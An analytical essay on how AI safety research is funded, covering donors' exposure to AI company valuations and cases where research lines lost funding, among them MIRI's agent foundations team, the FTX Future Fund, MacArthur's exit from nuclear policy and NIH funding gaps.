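Chen (2026) founded Manifund, so he knows the field's funders well. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, he says he suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are "pretty leveraged into AI".

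Future donors will be more exposed to the value of AI companies. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported a modelled projection by Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, that AI wealth would add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, across all causes, if Anthropic and OpenAI went public. Stan argued that money for independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on what those companies are worth.

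Anthropic went public on 19 November. Its employees' equity was worth over $270 billion at the end of the first day, according to Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*. The seven founders, with $166 billion between them, have pledged to give away 80% of their shares. The pledges are voluntary and revocable, according to Sloan, in *Anthropic founders' combined wealth jumps to $166 bn after record IPO*. Employees must wait up to six months to sell, and the founders up to a year.

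*Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*, in Dagens PS, reports that the shares had fallen below their offer price by the following Tuesday. A fall from the first day's close of $97.17 to $83 cuts the value of the founders' pledges by about $19 billion. That is more than ten times what all the funders in Manifund's table expect to give in 2026, though most of the pledged money may go to causes other than AI safety.

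The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #86* goes much further, claiming that Anthropic's leadership is roughly the sole funder of AI safety. Manifund's figures don't support this. None of its funder profiles names an Anthropic founder as a donor, although some donors are anonymous, and an early investor in Anthropic isn't one of its leaders. The Center had just led a public statement against Anthropic. It also worries that safety researchers might hesitate to criticise people who could fund them later, a concern that doesn't depend on the exaggerated claim.

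Some funders have limited their ties to AI companies. Astralis takes no money from the major AI companies or their employees. Since October, Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures have by default donated any shares they get from investing in AI and biosecurity companies as part of their grantmaking to the Against Malaria Foundation. They adopted this rule to keep their AI policy funding free of financial interests. It doesn't cover anything Moskovitz and Tuna own personally.

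### If AI progress stalls

If AI systems stopped improving for several years, forecasters would lengthen their timelines, which would make slow research more valuable. Investors would probably pay less for AI companies, so the donors' wealth would fall at the same time. Slow research could then lose funding when it is most valuable.

In the earlier model, a stall that restored the slow line's chance of finishing in time to 0.5 would bring the line's value back to 1.5 per dollar, about twice the old funding bar of 0.7. But a funder with less money has to raise its bar. Karnofsky's rule of thumb is that ten times the money does twice the good. Under that rule, a funder whose budget falls by 80% needs a bar of about 2.2, which is too high for the slow line to qualify. A cut of two thirds would be just enough to exclude it.

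Chen considers a crash in the value or revenue of the leading AI companies within two years, such as an 80% fall. He collected comments from about five people with relevant knowledge. One reported a 10% estimate from Claude and said their own guess would have been higher. This is thin evidence, but it suggests that people close to these funders don't dismiss the risk.

A donor's budget may fall less than the share price if the donor has other assets or keeps a reserve. Research might also become cheaper after a crash. Coefficient Giving says that some of the people it tries to hire could earn millions of dollars a year at AI companies, and a crash would shrink those offers.

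Share prices and timelines can also move separately. Chen gives the example of a government shutting down Anthropic in favour of another company's AI. Anthropic's investors would lose their money even if the technology kept advancing, and slow research would have less funding and no extra time.

But they share a cause often enough to worry about. In his letter, Berger writes that he used to expect progress to slow down, but each further year of fast progress made him more inclined to expect it to continue. He adds in a footnote that this is "exactly the sort of extrapolative expectations dynamic that can drive bubbles". If investors and grantmakers are both extrapolating from the same few years, a disappointing year would change both groups' minds.

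One of the people Chen consulted suggested that a crash might not matter, because funding would be worth much less if one happened. This is reasonable if the concern is total spending on AI safety, because when the danger is further away, there is less urgent work to fund, and governments and universities have longer to prepare.

The reply is less reassuring for anyone running a slow project. If a stall halved the value of every project, it would also halve the minimum value a project needed to get funded from a shrunken budget, so the slow project would still go unfunded. The reply also conflicts with Forethought's estimates, in which preventing an AI takeover is worth more if AI research becomes fully automated in 2035 than in 2027. On those figures, a delay of several years could make safety funding more valuable.

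Owning AI shares does help donors if AI advances quickly, because they then have more to spend when urgent work needs funding. The shares therefore hedge the funding of fast research but make the funding of slow research riskier.

### Sorting grants by time to payoff

The totals don't show whether funders have moved money from slow work to fast work, because no public record appears to sort grants by how long the research needs to produce results. Manifund's *Trace*, a database of AI safety grants, lists more than 4,900 of them, some from as early as 2007. Longterm Wiki's *Brief Analysis Of Op Technical Ai Safety Funding* summarises an earlier analysis of Open Philanthropy's technical grants by recipient and research direction. Records like these could be a starting point for sorting grants by how long the research needs.

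The length of a grant is a poor measure of how long the research will take to produce usable results. A one-year grant can pay for part of a programme that needs twenty years, and a three-year grant can fund a monitoring team that produces useful tools every month. Coders would need to use what the applicant and funder wrote at the time to estimate when someone outside the project could first use the results. They could sort these estimates into three categories, such as under two years, two to five, and more than five.

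The level of AI a project is meant for is an equally poor guide to how long the project will take. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* distinguishes safety techniques for language-model agents near human level from techniques that could scale to superintelligence. Some techniques in the second group might be ready in a year, while a doctorate on today's language models takes five.

Two people should code each grant without knowing its date or funder, since someone who expects to find a shift after 2025 could easily read one into the descriptions. Cohen's kappa measures how far their agreement exceeds what chance would produce. If they agree on 80% of grants and chance alone would give 50%, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.6. A low value would mean the categories were too vague to support any conclusion about a trend.

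One organisation may do both fast and slow work, so coders would need to treat large grants for its general costs differently, perhaps by dividing the money according to how its staff spend their time. They would also have to remove grants that one funder passes to another, and keep dated copies of the grant lists because the entries can change. In the two weeks to 1 October, Coefficient Giving's 2025 total for its catastrophic-risk fund fell from $97 million to $85 million, apparently because someone had changed the dates or categories of some grants. For the Tactical Opportunities Fund, Trace lists individual grants for only 9% of the estimated money.

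The analysis should then report the share and dollar amount of slow work before and after a dated timeline update, separately for each research line. A field could have five equal funders, and so an effective number of 5, while each is the only supporter of a different line, which leaves every line dependent on one funder's opinion. Conversely, Coefficient Giving could dominate the total while several smaller funders share the cost of theory.

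Even carefully coded grant records would omit projects that funders rejected and those that researchers never proposed. Manifund's platform is a partial exception because applicants post their proposals publicly, including unfunded ones. The larger funders could do the same study privately with their application files. If slow proposals arrived at the same rate after a timeline update but were funded less often, funders had become less willing to pay for them. If fewer arrived and the success rate held steady, researchers had probably changed their plans first.

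## Cases of AI safety work that was cut, and who decided

Grant records rarely include the reason a line of research ended, but the people involved have sometimes written it down. The best-documented case is the agent foundations team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that made agent foundations its main work in 2013. In June 2024, MIRI parted with the team because MIRI's leaders doubted the research would produce results in time.

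MIRI's own leaders decided to give up slow theoretical work, and they did so when MIRI had money in the bank. The case therefore fits the claim less well than it first appears to, although MIRI had depended on one large funder and most of its researchers expected advanced AI within ten years.

### A sceptical funder that kept paying

Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, made four grants towards MIRI's general costs, worth $14.6 million in total.

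| Year | Amount | Reasons Open Philanthropy gave |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | MIRI had described the problem of giving AI the right values early on, and its research might improve |
| 2017 | $3,750,000 over three years | A very positive outside review of one result, and less worry that a large grant would look like an endorsement |
| 2019 | $2,652,500 over two years | Much the same pros and cons as before, with a committee setting the amount |
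| 2020 | $7,703,750 over two years | The same as in 2019 |

Open Philanthropy made its 2016 grant "despite our strong reservations about MIRI’s research". One was about timelines. An abstract of Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2016) mentions a consensus that MIRI's theory was unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Deep learning, the training of large neural networks, is how companies build today's leading systems. So Open Philanthropy knew the main timeline objection to agent foundations before it gave MIRI 97% of the money.

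Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017) explains why the next grant was so much larger. A machine-learning researcher whom at least one close adviser considered outstanding had praised MIRI's work on logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to unproven mathematical statements. Most of the advice Open Philanthropy received still left it sceptical, but it now thought the research had a "nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable", partly because it differed so much from other safety research. In the model above, too, a high value if the research succeeds can make up for a low chance of finishing in time.

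The later grants relied less on any one person's opinion. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019) describes a committee that set the amount by combining its members' judgements, and Open Philanthropy used the same method in 2020.

By then MIRI would have lost much of its funding if Open Philanthropy had changed its mind. MIRI (2020) expected Open Philanthropy to cover about 60% of its budgets for 2020 and 2021. Of the roughly $6.4 million MIRI received in 2020, 69% came from Open Philanthropy, 14% from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the rest from other donors. The effective number of funders was therefore about two, even if all of them decided independently.

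MIRI lost one expected donor but still received its full 2020 grant. About $1.5 million of the grant was supposed to come from Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency trading platform BitMEX, through a new partnership with Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy decided not to go ahead with the partnership, and other funders supplied the money instead.

### Slow progress and short timelines

Agent foundations was MIRI's main research until 2017, when MIRI moved most of its effort to a new, more engineering-heavy programme. Open Philanthropy increased its support for MIRI the same year. The new programme looked for ways to build AI that people could align without depending on the usual training methods. Agent foundations work continued on a smaller scale.

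The new programme did not last either. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), executive director Nate Soares wrote that it had "largely failed". He and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main focus. Soares was unsure whether MIRI had carried out the work badly, the problem was too hard or the underlying theory was wrong. Another reason he gave was that the research was moving too slowly, given how soon AGI might arrive and how difficult alignment seemed.

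That reason combines two beliefs, one about how much time is left and one about how much time the research needs. They are hard to separate because a change in either can have the same effect. If AI is equally likely to arrive in each year, given that it hasn't already, and its median arrival is nine years away, a ten-year research programme has a 46% chance of finishing first. That chance falls to 21% if the programme turns out to need twenty years, or if it still needs ten but the median arrival is only four and a half years away.

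A research leader who says "we are running out of time" could be reacting to bad results, a timeline update or both. In 2020 the emphasis was on bad results. MIRI had made little progress on the research that excited its leaders most, and Soares did not say that his timeline had recently shortened. The 2020 decision is therefore a poor example of research ending because a forecast changed.

Lack of money cannot explain why MIRI cut the programme, since it had received so much support in 2020 that it chose not to hold a formal fundraiser. Some staff left for other work, some tried to rescue parts of the programme, and others moved to different experiments. In 2021 and 2022 MIRI kept the agent foundations team at the same size but did not try to expand it.

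There is better evidence of a timeline update in 2023. MIRI (2024) wrote in its January strategy update that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of its staff had expected. They already had short timelines, and the new models made some of them more pessimistic because AGI seemed to need fewer further advances. In a poll of most MIRI researchers in autumn 2023, the median estimate of the time until AGI was nine years, and one person's estimate was 52 years.

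MIRI's alternatives to technical research had also improved. Policymakers and the public were taking the risk of extinction from AI more seriously than MIRI's leaders had expected, and the leaders now thought governments might agree to halt the development of AI smarter than humans. When MIRI (2023) announced Malo Bourgon as its new chief executive, it said policy and communications had replaced technical research as its top priorities.

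Even much longer timelines might not have restored the leaders' confidence in theoretical research. Soares and Yudkowsky thought people should not attempt technical alignment at their present level of intelligence. They favoured enhancing human intelligence first, so that smarter people could solve the problem. On that view, ten more years would add little to the value of ordinary researchers' work.

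MIRI (2024) announced the end of the team in its June newsletter. Soares and Yudkowsky had set up the team and sponsored it within MIRI, but as AI advanced, they became more pessimistic about this kind of work "yielding significant results within the relevant timeframes". MIRI considered changing the team's focus, or letting it become an independent group that used MIRI's legal and administrative structure but had its own restricted funding, as AI Impacts did. Its leaders decided instead to part ways with the team.

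MIRI still had money in December 2024, when it expected to finish the year with $16 million in reserves, enough for just over two years (MIRI, 2024). It had spent less than planned that year, and its investments had done well. It expected to spend more in 2025 as it hired for communications and technical AI governance.

There is little sign that MIRI's leaders were following funders' wishes. The alignment research they were giving up had attracted MIRI's largest grants, and they did not know how many of that research's funders would also pay for policy work. They thought the new strategy might be easier to fund, or harder, in which case they would have to scale back their plans.

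MIRI's leaders lost confidence before the clearest timeline update. MIRI mentions no funder's decision in its account of either change. We can't tell what Open Philanthropy would have done if MIRI had asked for another large grant for theory in 2022, because MIRI held no formal fundraiser between 2019 and the end of 2024.

The case does support a version of the claim on a smaller scale. Soares and Yudkowsky controlled the team's place at MIRI much as a sole funder controls a grant. They shared many beliefs, and when both lost hope, the team had no other sponsor inside the organisation. Several more donors to MIRI's general budget would not have changed that, though a donor who gave money only for agent foundations might have made the team harder to drop.

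Some people at MIRI disagreed with the new strategy. In a note to the January update, Lisa Thiergart argued that research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium and long term. She wanted MIRI to keep a substantial focus on research and use its experience in agent foundations to develop theory that could support regulation. This would have made some of the theory useful sooner, which is another way to respond to a short timeline.

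A commenter on the update objected to the leaders' pessimism, arguing that perhaps 10 to 20 people had tried original approaches to alignment, many with similar assumptions, so their failure was weak evidence that the problem was too hard. The commenter cited cases from physics and biology in which a new idea suddenly made a confusing subject clear. The point about similar assumptions is a good one, even though the cases are all successes that a funder in 1900 would have struggled to pick out.

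A commenter on the June newsletter objected, asking why MIRI, whose main policy goal was to pause AI, would not at least host research for people to continue during the pause. A pause would give the theorists the time that MIRI's leaders thought they lacked. Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that the leadership did not have enough hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it, though he thought it was good that the research existed. He added that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research. His answer suggests that the leaders doubted agent foundations whatever the timeline.

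### What happened to the theorists

The researchers left MIRI, but according to the newsletter, the team, including Scott Garrabrant, would continue as independent researchers. Abram Demski, his co-author on *Embedded Agency*, described the change that August in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (Demski, 2024). He had been out of a job for a little over a month and had no funding yet. Discussions about the team's future, and then grant and job applications, had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year.

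He planned to continue his main line of research, which he calls tiling agents. It is about when an AI that can change itself, or build a successor, will preserve properties that matter for safety. People inside and outside MIRI had told him to keep doing roughly what he was doing.

Demski also asked readers to support him through the crowdfunding site Patreon. One reader calculated that Demski would need hundreds of supporters at his highest donation level to make a salary. Others told him to offer higher levels, and someone soon signed up for a new $500 level. Crowdfunding gives a researcher many independent funders, but at first it brought Demski far less than MIRI could pay.

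Another person in the field had written an open letter against closing the team but never published it. The letter argued that theory should be ready in case AI systems could soon help to develop it, and Nesov later made a similar argument. After talking to the researchers, the letter's author decided they would be better off in an organisation that believed in their work. The author was helping them find a legal home, but they had not yet agreed on a leader or a shared agenda.

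This loss is milder than the complete stop in the model above. The people stayed in the field, along with much of their knowledge, but they lost their salaries, a shared institution and months of research time. MIRI told them of its decision while it still had reserves, yet Demski had no funding weeks after he left.

Secrecy can make the loss worse, because private results are harder for others to pick up when a group closes. MIRI kept most of its newer research private by default because it feared speeding up the development of dangerous AI. Demski thought this had slowed the research by cutting it off from outside feedback, and he planned to work more openly.

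In comments on a fundraising post by MIRI (2025), one employee called the agent foundations team "a slam dunk at the time" because its ideas had become basic to later discussions of agency. The employee thought a large research push in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. These are personal opinions from someone explaining MIRI's work to possible donors, so they are weak evidence of the value of the agent foundations work. They are stronger evidence that a supporter of ambitious research may still think a particular attempt deserved to end.

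### The FTX Future Fund

In 2022, the FTX Future Fund, a large funder that gave away money from the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, announced an AI Worldview Prize. It offered large sums for arguments that would substantially change its forecasts about AI. The fund said publicly that different forecasts would change how it gave its money.

Most funders don't say whether their beliefs affect their grants, so the prize is useful evidence for that part of the claim. However, entrants could argue that AI would arrive either sooner or later, and a persuasive case for a later date could have made slow research more attractive. The prize also shows only what the fund intended to do, because FTX collapsed that November, before the contest had finished.

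The collapse ended all the fund's giving, whatever its staff thought of the projects. It also led Open Philanthropy to pause most new commitments in AI risk, biosecurity and the growth of the effective altruism community while it decided on a new funding bar. It still made some grants, mostly time-sensitive ones that seemed very likely to clear any bar it might choose. The pause ended once staff had enough guidance to judge applications again.

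When one funder disappears, its applicants turn to those that remain, which then have more good projects to choose from and can set a higher bar. Two funders can therefore reduce their giving together even if neither copies the other's forecast. The exception for urgent grants may also have favoured fast work, because a project that needs ten years can usually wait a month. But a researcher whose salary was about to run out could still have had an urgent case, even if their research was slow.

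### Cuts with other stated causes

In June 2024, the same month that MIRI parted with its theorists, Good Ventures narrowed its giving. Berger (2024) wrote in *An update from Good Ventures* that the foundation would leave a few smaller areas, which received less than 5% of its annual grants, and stop expanding into new causes. It planned to keep increasing its grants in most areas it already supported.

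Good Ventures' limited capacity to oversee its giving was part of the explanation. Open Philanthropy warned applicants that it would set a higher bar for grants that might use up the foundation's "bandwidth", meaning the time and attention of the people behind Good Ventures.

A small share of a large funder's budget can be most of the money in a small field. If a foundation that gives away $1 billion a year stops funding an area that receives 1% of it, that area loses $10 million a year. The online forum that carried Berger's post filed it under several topics, including artificial sentience (whether AI systems could have experiences). Manifund now lists AI welfare as one of Macroscopic's interests, so work on that question still has at least one large potential donor.

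Scarce attention was also one reason the Long-Term Future Fund closed in August 2026. One of its managers explained in EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that full-time grantmakers spend too little time on research or running organisations to develop deep views of their own, which makes it hard for them to back promising ideas that others overlook. The managers also had other work that they thought would do more good, including a new funding platform.

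The remaining reason was friction with the Centre for Effective Altruism, which housed the fund. Some of the grants that most excited the manager, such as those to individuals, to companies or for work close to policy, were legally awkward or risky for the Centre's reputation. The manager had begun to avoid considering such grants. Independent theorists like those who left MIRI often need grants to individuals, so such friction can hurt slow research even if nobody doubts that it will finish in time.

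AI progress did influence the decision in a different way. The manager wrote that the field had changed a great deal as AI advanced, and wanted funders to notice important changes and change direction quickly. That is a reason to change how grantmakers work, and the manager did not argue in the post that slow research had become less valuable. But a fund that values changing direction quickly may be less willing to support the same project for ten years.

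When the fund closed, its managers set aside about $2.8 million for existing applications and other projects, mostly through Lightcone Commons, and about $0.9 million for its successor, the Transformative AI Fund. They forwarded most applications to Lightcone Commons with the applicants' permission. EA Funds describes the successor's funding as fast, aimed at early-stage projects and tolerant of failure. That tolerance should help unusual theoretical work get started, but researchers would need other funders to continue it for many years.

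The stated reasons for two other cuts did not involve a funder's forecast. In October 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew a grant for John Wentworth, who works on foundational theory, calling his public statements objectionable and contrary to its values. He had already received an earlier, smaller grant, but the funders would not pay the rest.

A company can also end safety research it funds itself. OpenAI started its Superalignment team in 2023 and gave it four years to solve the alignment problem. MIRI's June 2024 newsletter reported that the team had disbanded after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company. Leike said the team had struggled to get enough computing power and that OpenAI had prioritized products over safety. The team lasted about one year, and even the planned four would have been short for foundational research. A theorist who leaves a nonprofit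 for a company to avoid relying on one philanthropic funder will still rely on one employer.

Timelines may have mattered in some of these decisions, since people do not always give all their reasons in public. A grantmaker who doubted that a project would finish in time might find it easier to mention staff capacity. But the fact that these cuts happened while timelines were short is not enough to show that timelines drove them.

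### Theory that gained money in 2026

Shorter timelines do not always drive funders away from theory. Several forecasters shortened their timelines in spring 2026, and Coefficient Giving's head of AI grantmaking said hers had shortened too. That July, Coefficient Giving still granted $160 million to Resolution, a research organisation that works on rigorous alignment theory and experiments.

Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a $108 million base and another $52 million that depends on how hiring goes and how much computing power is needed. The base includes a small budget for grants to other alignment researchers and for shared infrastructure in the field. The whole grant is 11 times as large as all of Open Philanthropy's general support for MIRI from 2016 to 2020. It was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation.

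Resolution used short timelines to argue for the grant. It believes superintelligence could arrive in the next few years, and that AI companies are moving much faster than the academics and small nonprofits that work on theory. It also thinks that the best AI systems can now make significant theoretical progress, and that theory offers more ways to check an AI's answers than experiments in which the AI only tries to raise a score.

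In the model above, the same news about AI might end one line of theory and attract money to another, because faster AI can shorten both the time available and the time required. The slow line needed ten years, and the timeline update cut its value to 0.6 per dollar, below the bar of 0.7. If AI assistance halves the time it needs, the chance of finishing within five years is 0.5 after the update, so the line is worth 1.5 per dollar, the same as before the update.

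AI can rescue a long line of research only if it speeds up the slowest part. If proofs take five of the ten years and AI can do them almost at once, the research needs about five years. If people must still spend nine years finding the right definitions, it needs at least nine. In experiments by Kirgis and colleagues, AI agents did poorly on open-ended questions, which suggests that many theories may be closer to the second case. Resolution's bet could still succeed if models improve or its own researchers supply the definitions.

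By the definition used here, most of Resolution's programme does not seem to be long-horizon work. Its staff hope theory will produce results soon enough to matter if superintelligence comes within a few years. Its methods might eventually help theorists whose research takes longer, and its small grants budget could support some of them directly. But a funder could spend record amounts on automated theory and still refuse to fund a doctorate or a branch of agent foundations that AI cannot yet speed up.

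Resolution also depends on one funder, as MIRI largely did in 2020. Coefficient Giving will be its only source of money at first, and Resolution hopes to raise more from several donors once it can show results. If Coefficient Giving later decided that automated theory was a mistake, the remaining donors would find it hard to replace the money because of Resolution's size.

Some smaller grants look more like support for slow research. Manifund records $10 million from Coefficient Giving for an institute that the mathematician and Fields Medalist Jacob Tsimerman is setting up. An institute can train people and keep research on a subject going as forecasts change, though it could also concentrate on quick results with AI. Longterm Wiki's *The University of Texas at Austin* (2026) lists a $1.65 million grant from Coefficient Giving in May 2025 for research on AI safety and computational complexity,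 the theory of how hard problems are for computers. University research of this kind often involves doctoral students and can take years to affect practice.

The Corrigibility Research Fund, which supports work on making AI accept correction and shutdown by people, awards far smaller amounts. Its first round in 2026 gave $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants, an average of $16,500 each. That could fund someone for a few months to develop an idea, but not for a doctorate.

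The fund had also paid $75,000 in prizes for existing work by the end of September. When funders award prizes for finished research, they don't have to guess whether it will be done before advanced AI arrives. But researchers need another source of income while doing the work, and they take on the risk that the project will be slow. Prizes are therefore more useful to a tenured professor than to someone in Demski's position after he left MIRI.

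These grants contradict the broad claim that shorter timelines make funders abandon theory. But the largest grant went to people who promised to speed theory up, so funders may still have become less willing to pay for theory that needs many years.

Among the cuts for which the decision-makers gave reasons, those at MIRI come closest to the claim about timelines.

| Work or funding that ended | Who decided | Reason given | Part played by timelines | What happened next |
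|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's 2017 research programme, 2020 | MIRI's research leaders | Little progress and lost confidence | Partial: progress seemed too slow for the time left | Some staff left, and others tried to rescue the work or changed direction |
| MIRI's agent foundations team, 2024 | MIRI's leaders | Doubt that results would come in time | Large, alongside doubts about the research itself | Members planned to work independently, and Demski initially had no funding |
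| FTX Future Fund's grants, 2022 | Nobody chose to cut them on their merits | FTX collapsed | None in the collapse, though the fund had tied its giving to its forecasts | Open Philanthropy temporarily paused most new commitments in related areas |
| Some smaller areas at Good Ventures, 2024 | Good Ventures | Limited capacity | None stated | Other donors had to decide whether to replace the money |
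| OpenAI's Superalignment team, 2024 | OpenAI | Its leaders had left, and Leike complained of too little computing power | None stated for the closure | The team disbanded |
| Long-Term Future Fund, 2026 | The fund's managers | Limits of full-time grantmaking, other opportunities and institutional friction | Indirect: fast AI progress made quick reorientation more important | Money and applications went to other funds |
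| Grant to Wentworth, 2026 | Survival and Flourishing Fund and its funders | His public statements | None stated | He kept an earlier grant but lost the rest |

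## Natural experiments from sciences that lost a main funder

AI safety has too few cases to show what usually happens to researchers after a funder leaves. Older sciences have lost funders many times, and some of those losses were natural experiments. Some researchers lost money by chance or because of an administrative rule while very similar ones kept it, so economists could compare the two groups.

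The case most like AI safety, nuclear weapons policy, has no comparison group. The MacArthur Foundation, for years one of the field's largest private funders, decided in late 2020 to leave it. Its evaluators then spent 20 months interviewing grantees, experts and other funders.

### MacArthur leaves nuclear security

The MacArthur Foundation paid think tanks, university programmes and campaign groups to study nuclear policy, brief officials and keep informal talks going between rival governments. The foundation's *Nuclear Challenges* puts this funding at $460 million over three decades, plus $100 million between 2015 and 2020.

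Estimates of MacArthur's share of private funding vary widely. *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma, 2022) used a database of peace and security grants and found that MacArthur gave about $15 million of the $47 million a year, or 32%. MacArthur's own estimate was around 45%. Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Are an Ever Present Danger* put it at nearly 60%, but for a single year. All three are below Coefficient Giving's 72% share of the AI safety funding in Manifund's table for 2025.

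The $100 million was a "Big Bet", MacArthur's name for a programme with a fixed end. Its goal was an international agreement by 2030 to stop producing highly enriched uranium and plutonium that could be used in weapons, and to eliminate the stockpiles. As a step towards this, MacArthur wanted the treaties and norms that restrain nuclear weapons to be stable by 2025.

ORS Impact's *Nuclear Challenges* (2020), the evaluation behind MacArthur's decision to end the programme, covered 228 grants to 88 organisations. It credited grantees with making practical policy proposals, keeping diplomatic channels open and contributing to national decisions, such as the closure of a plutonium reprocessing facility in South Carolina. But it found no "clear line of sight" to the 2025 goal unless both the political situation and MacArthur's strategy changed. The foundation's *Hard Choices and Inspiring Creativity*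 gives the same reason for the decision.

Some people in the field doubt that this was the main reason. Todd's *Here’s the funding gap that gets me the most emotionally worked up* described the loss of funding for nuclear policy, and a commenter replied that the evaluation judged only the strategy on weapons material. ORS Impact had warned readers not to apply its findings to the wider field. The commenter thought internal politics and changing priorities drove the withdrawal. The dates fit that explanation. According to Inside Philanthropy's *MacArthur’s Big Bets Are Winding Down*, a new president took over in 2019, and Emma Belcher, who had led the nuclear programme, left for another funder in 2020. The programme had lost its sponsors inside the organisation, as MIRI's theorists had.

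Daryl Kimball, who runs the Arms Control Association, told Inside Philanthropy that experts had been working on weapons material since the 1960s, and that it could be unrealistic to expect a transformation within five to ten years. MacArthur judged slow nuclear policy work against a near deadline, roughly as a funder with short timelines might judge theoretical AI safety research. However, MacArthur had set the deadline itself, and its reason for leaving was not that it expected nuclear war sooner.

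The MacArthur Foundation told grantees in 2021 that it would end its nuclear funding, gave them about three years to prepare, and committed a final $30 million. Its *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024) covers nearly $26 million of this and rates progress as none, some, mixed or good.

| Purpose of the final grants | Amount | Grantees | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
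| Keep the field's main organisations going | $12.8M | 10 | Good |
| Bring in new people and organisations | $5.5M | 13 | Mixed |
| Challenge the theory of deterrence | $4.3M | 5 | Some |
| Limit the risks from expanding nuclear power | $3.1M | 5 | Some |

MacArthur's grants for deterrence theory are the most similar to agent foundations. MacArthur hoped they would produce research that could start a new phase of the theory. The evaluators observed that two years was too short for much rigorous research. The grantees had built a network and started projects, but were still working on the scholarship.

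### What happened to the nuclear field

All ten main organisations tried to raise new money, and nearly half found some replacement funding before MacArthur left. Most were still worried about whether they could continue as before. A couple thought that they or the whole field were in crisis, and a couple were confident.

The damage to each organisation depended on how much of its money had come from MacArthur. Tierney, who runs the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, told supporters it would lose $335,000 a year. He later told Inside Philanthropy the Center was very stable and would adjust. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, one of MacArthur's largest grantees, spent $5.5 million more than it received in 2022 but had net assets of $79 million. Groups without reserves or other donors were in more danger, and Toma's map of the field's grants showed several organisations with few major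 funders besides MacArthur.

Some changes from this period are easy to misattribute to the loss of MacArthur's funding. The campaign groups Global Zero and Beyond the Bomb merged, but Toma reported their plan in June 2022, when MacArthur was still making grants. Global Zero's *Consolidation and Redesign* presents the merger as a way to become more agile and open up new career paths.

There is less evidence about individual researchers. Toma predicted "a massive, potentially irreversible, brain drain" with very high confidence. The evaluators did not count departures, but a few grantees told them that women and people of colour who had recently entered the field were the first to leave, because of limited funding and poor working conditions. If newcomers generally leave first, a field can keep most of its well-known experts for years after a cut while losing the people who would have succeeded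 them. The interviews ended in July 2024, about seven months after MacArthur stopped making grants, which would be too early to detect most of that loss.

MacArthur's money proved harder to replace than people expected. In 2022 Toma estimated that the field would be only about $5 million a year short after 2023, because Longview planned to give around $10 million a year. Founders Pledge's *Explaining a small PPF grant on nuclear security* put the shortfall at over $7 million. According to Todd, Longview's money was going to come from the FTX Future Fund. After FTX collapsed, Longview had only about $500,000 to allocate to nuclear weapons policy in 2023. At that level, the shortfall on Toma's figures would have been about $14.5 million a year, nearly three times Toma's estimate.

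Open Philanthropy was another possible replacement, but it raised its funding bar and concentrated on AI safety and biosecurity. Within about two years, the nuclear field had lost one funder to a change of strategy, a second to a financial collapse, and this possible third.

In April 2025, more than a year after MacArthur's grantmaking ended, the Carnegie Corporation of New York, by then the largest private funder in the field, launched a consortium with $10.2 million to give over two years (Arms Control Association, *Who Will Lead the Effort to Reduce the Nuclear Threat?*, 2025). That is $5.1 million a year, about a third of what MacArthur used to give annually.

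### Short gaps in funding

The effect of lost funding on people is easier to measure in biomedical research. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) pays for much of it through a grant called the R01, which usually lasts four or five years. A laboratory head must then apply to renew it, and the renewal can arrive late.

*Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt and colleagues, 2024) linked university payment records to earnings and tax records to follow laboratory staff into their next jobs. It compared changes in outcomes for staff whose laboratories had a funding gap of more than 30 days with changes for staff whose laboratories had none. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the influence of anything that affects both groups equally, such as a weak job market.

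In laboratories with only one R01, a funding gap raised the chance that a staff member was not working in the United States by 3 percentage points, or 40%, which implies a rise from about 7.5% to about 10.5%. *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* also reports that about half of the people pushed out of work appear to have left the country permanently and were 90% less likely to publish. For every 1,000 staff, then, a gap would put about 30 more people out of work in the US, and about 15 of them would leave the country permanently.

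Most people stayed, which is reassuring, but their funding was only delayed. The laboratories had reason to hope that the money would return, so their staff had reason to wait. If a funder drops a line of research because it expects AI to arrive too soon for the work to be useful, researchers have no reason to wait, and more of them would probably leave.

Work can slow sharply even while most of the staff remain. In *Science, interrupted*, Tham studied laboratories from three months before a funding delay to a year after it. Interrupted laboratories cut their spending by 50% over that period, and by more than 90% in the worst month. Laboratories with other grants coped better, presumably because they could pay people from one grant while they waited for another. A second grant helped even when it came from the same agency, as long as the two did not lapse at the same time.

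The large cuts to American science since 2025 may eventually provide better evidence about longer funding losses. ITIF's *US Brain Drain Threatens Scientific and Biopharmaceutical Leadership* (2025) counted 12,588 new NIH grants in 2025, 22% fewer than the 2015 to 2024 average of 16,099 a year. NIH awarded 24% fewer R01s and funded fewer early-career researchers than in any similar period since 2016. These figures count grants, and the brain drain in the title is a prediction. Finding out who left science will take several years of employment records.

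Even then, economists may struggle to measure the effect because the cuts reached so many fields at once. Tham and colleagues could compare laboratories whose funding was interrupted with others whose funding continued in the same year. If every funder of agent foundations stopped in the same month, no similar theorists would still have funding to serve as a comparison group.

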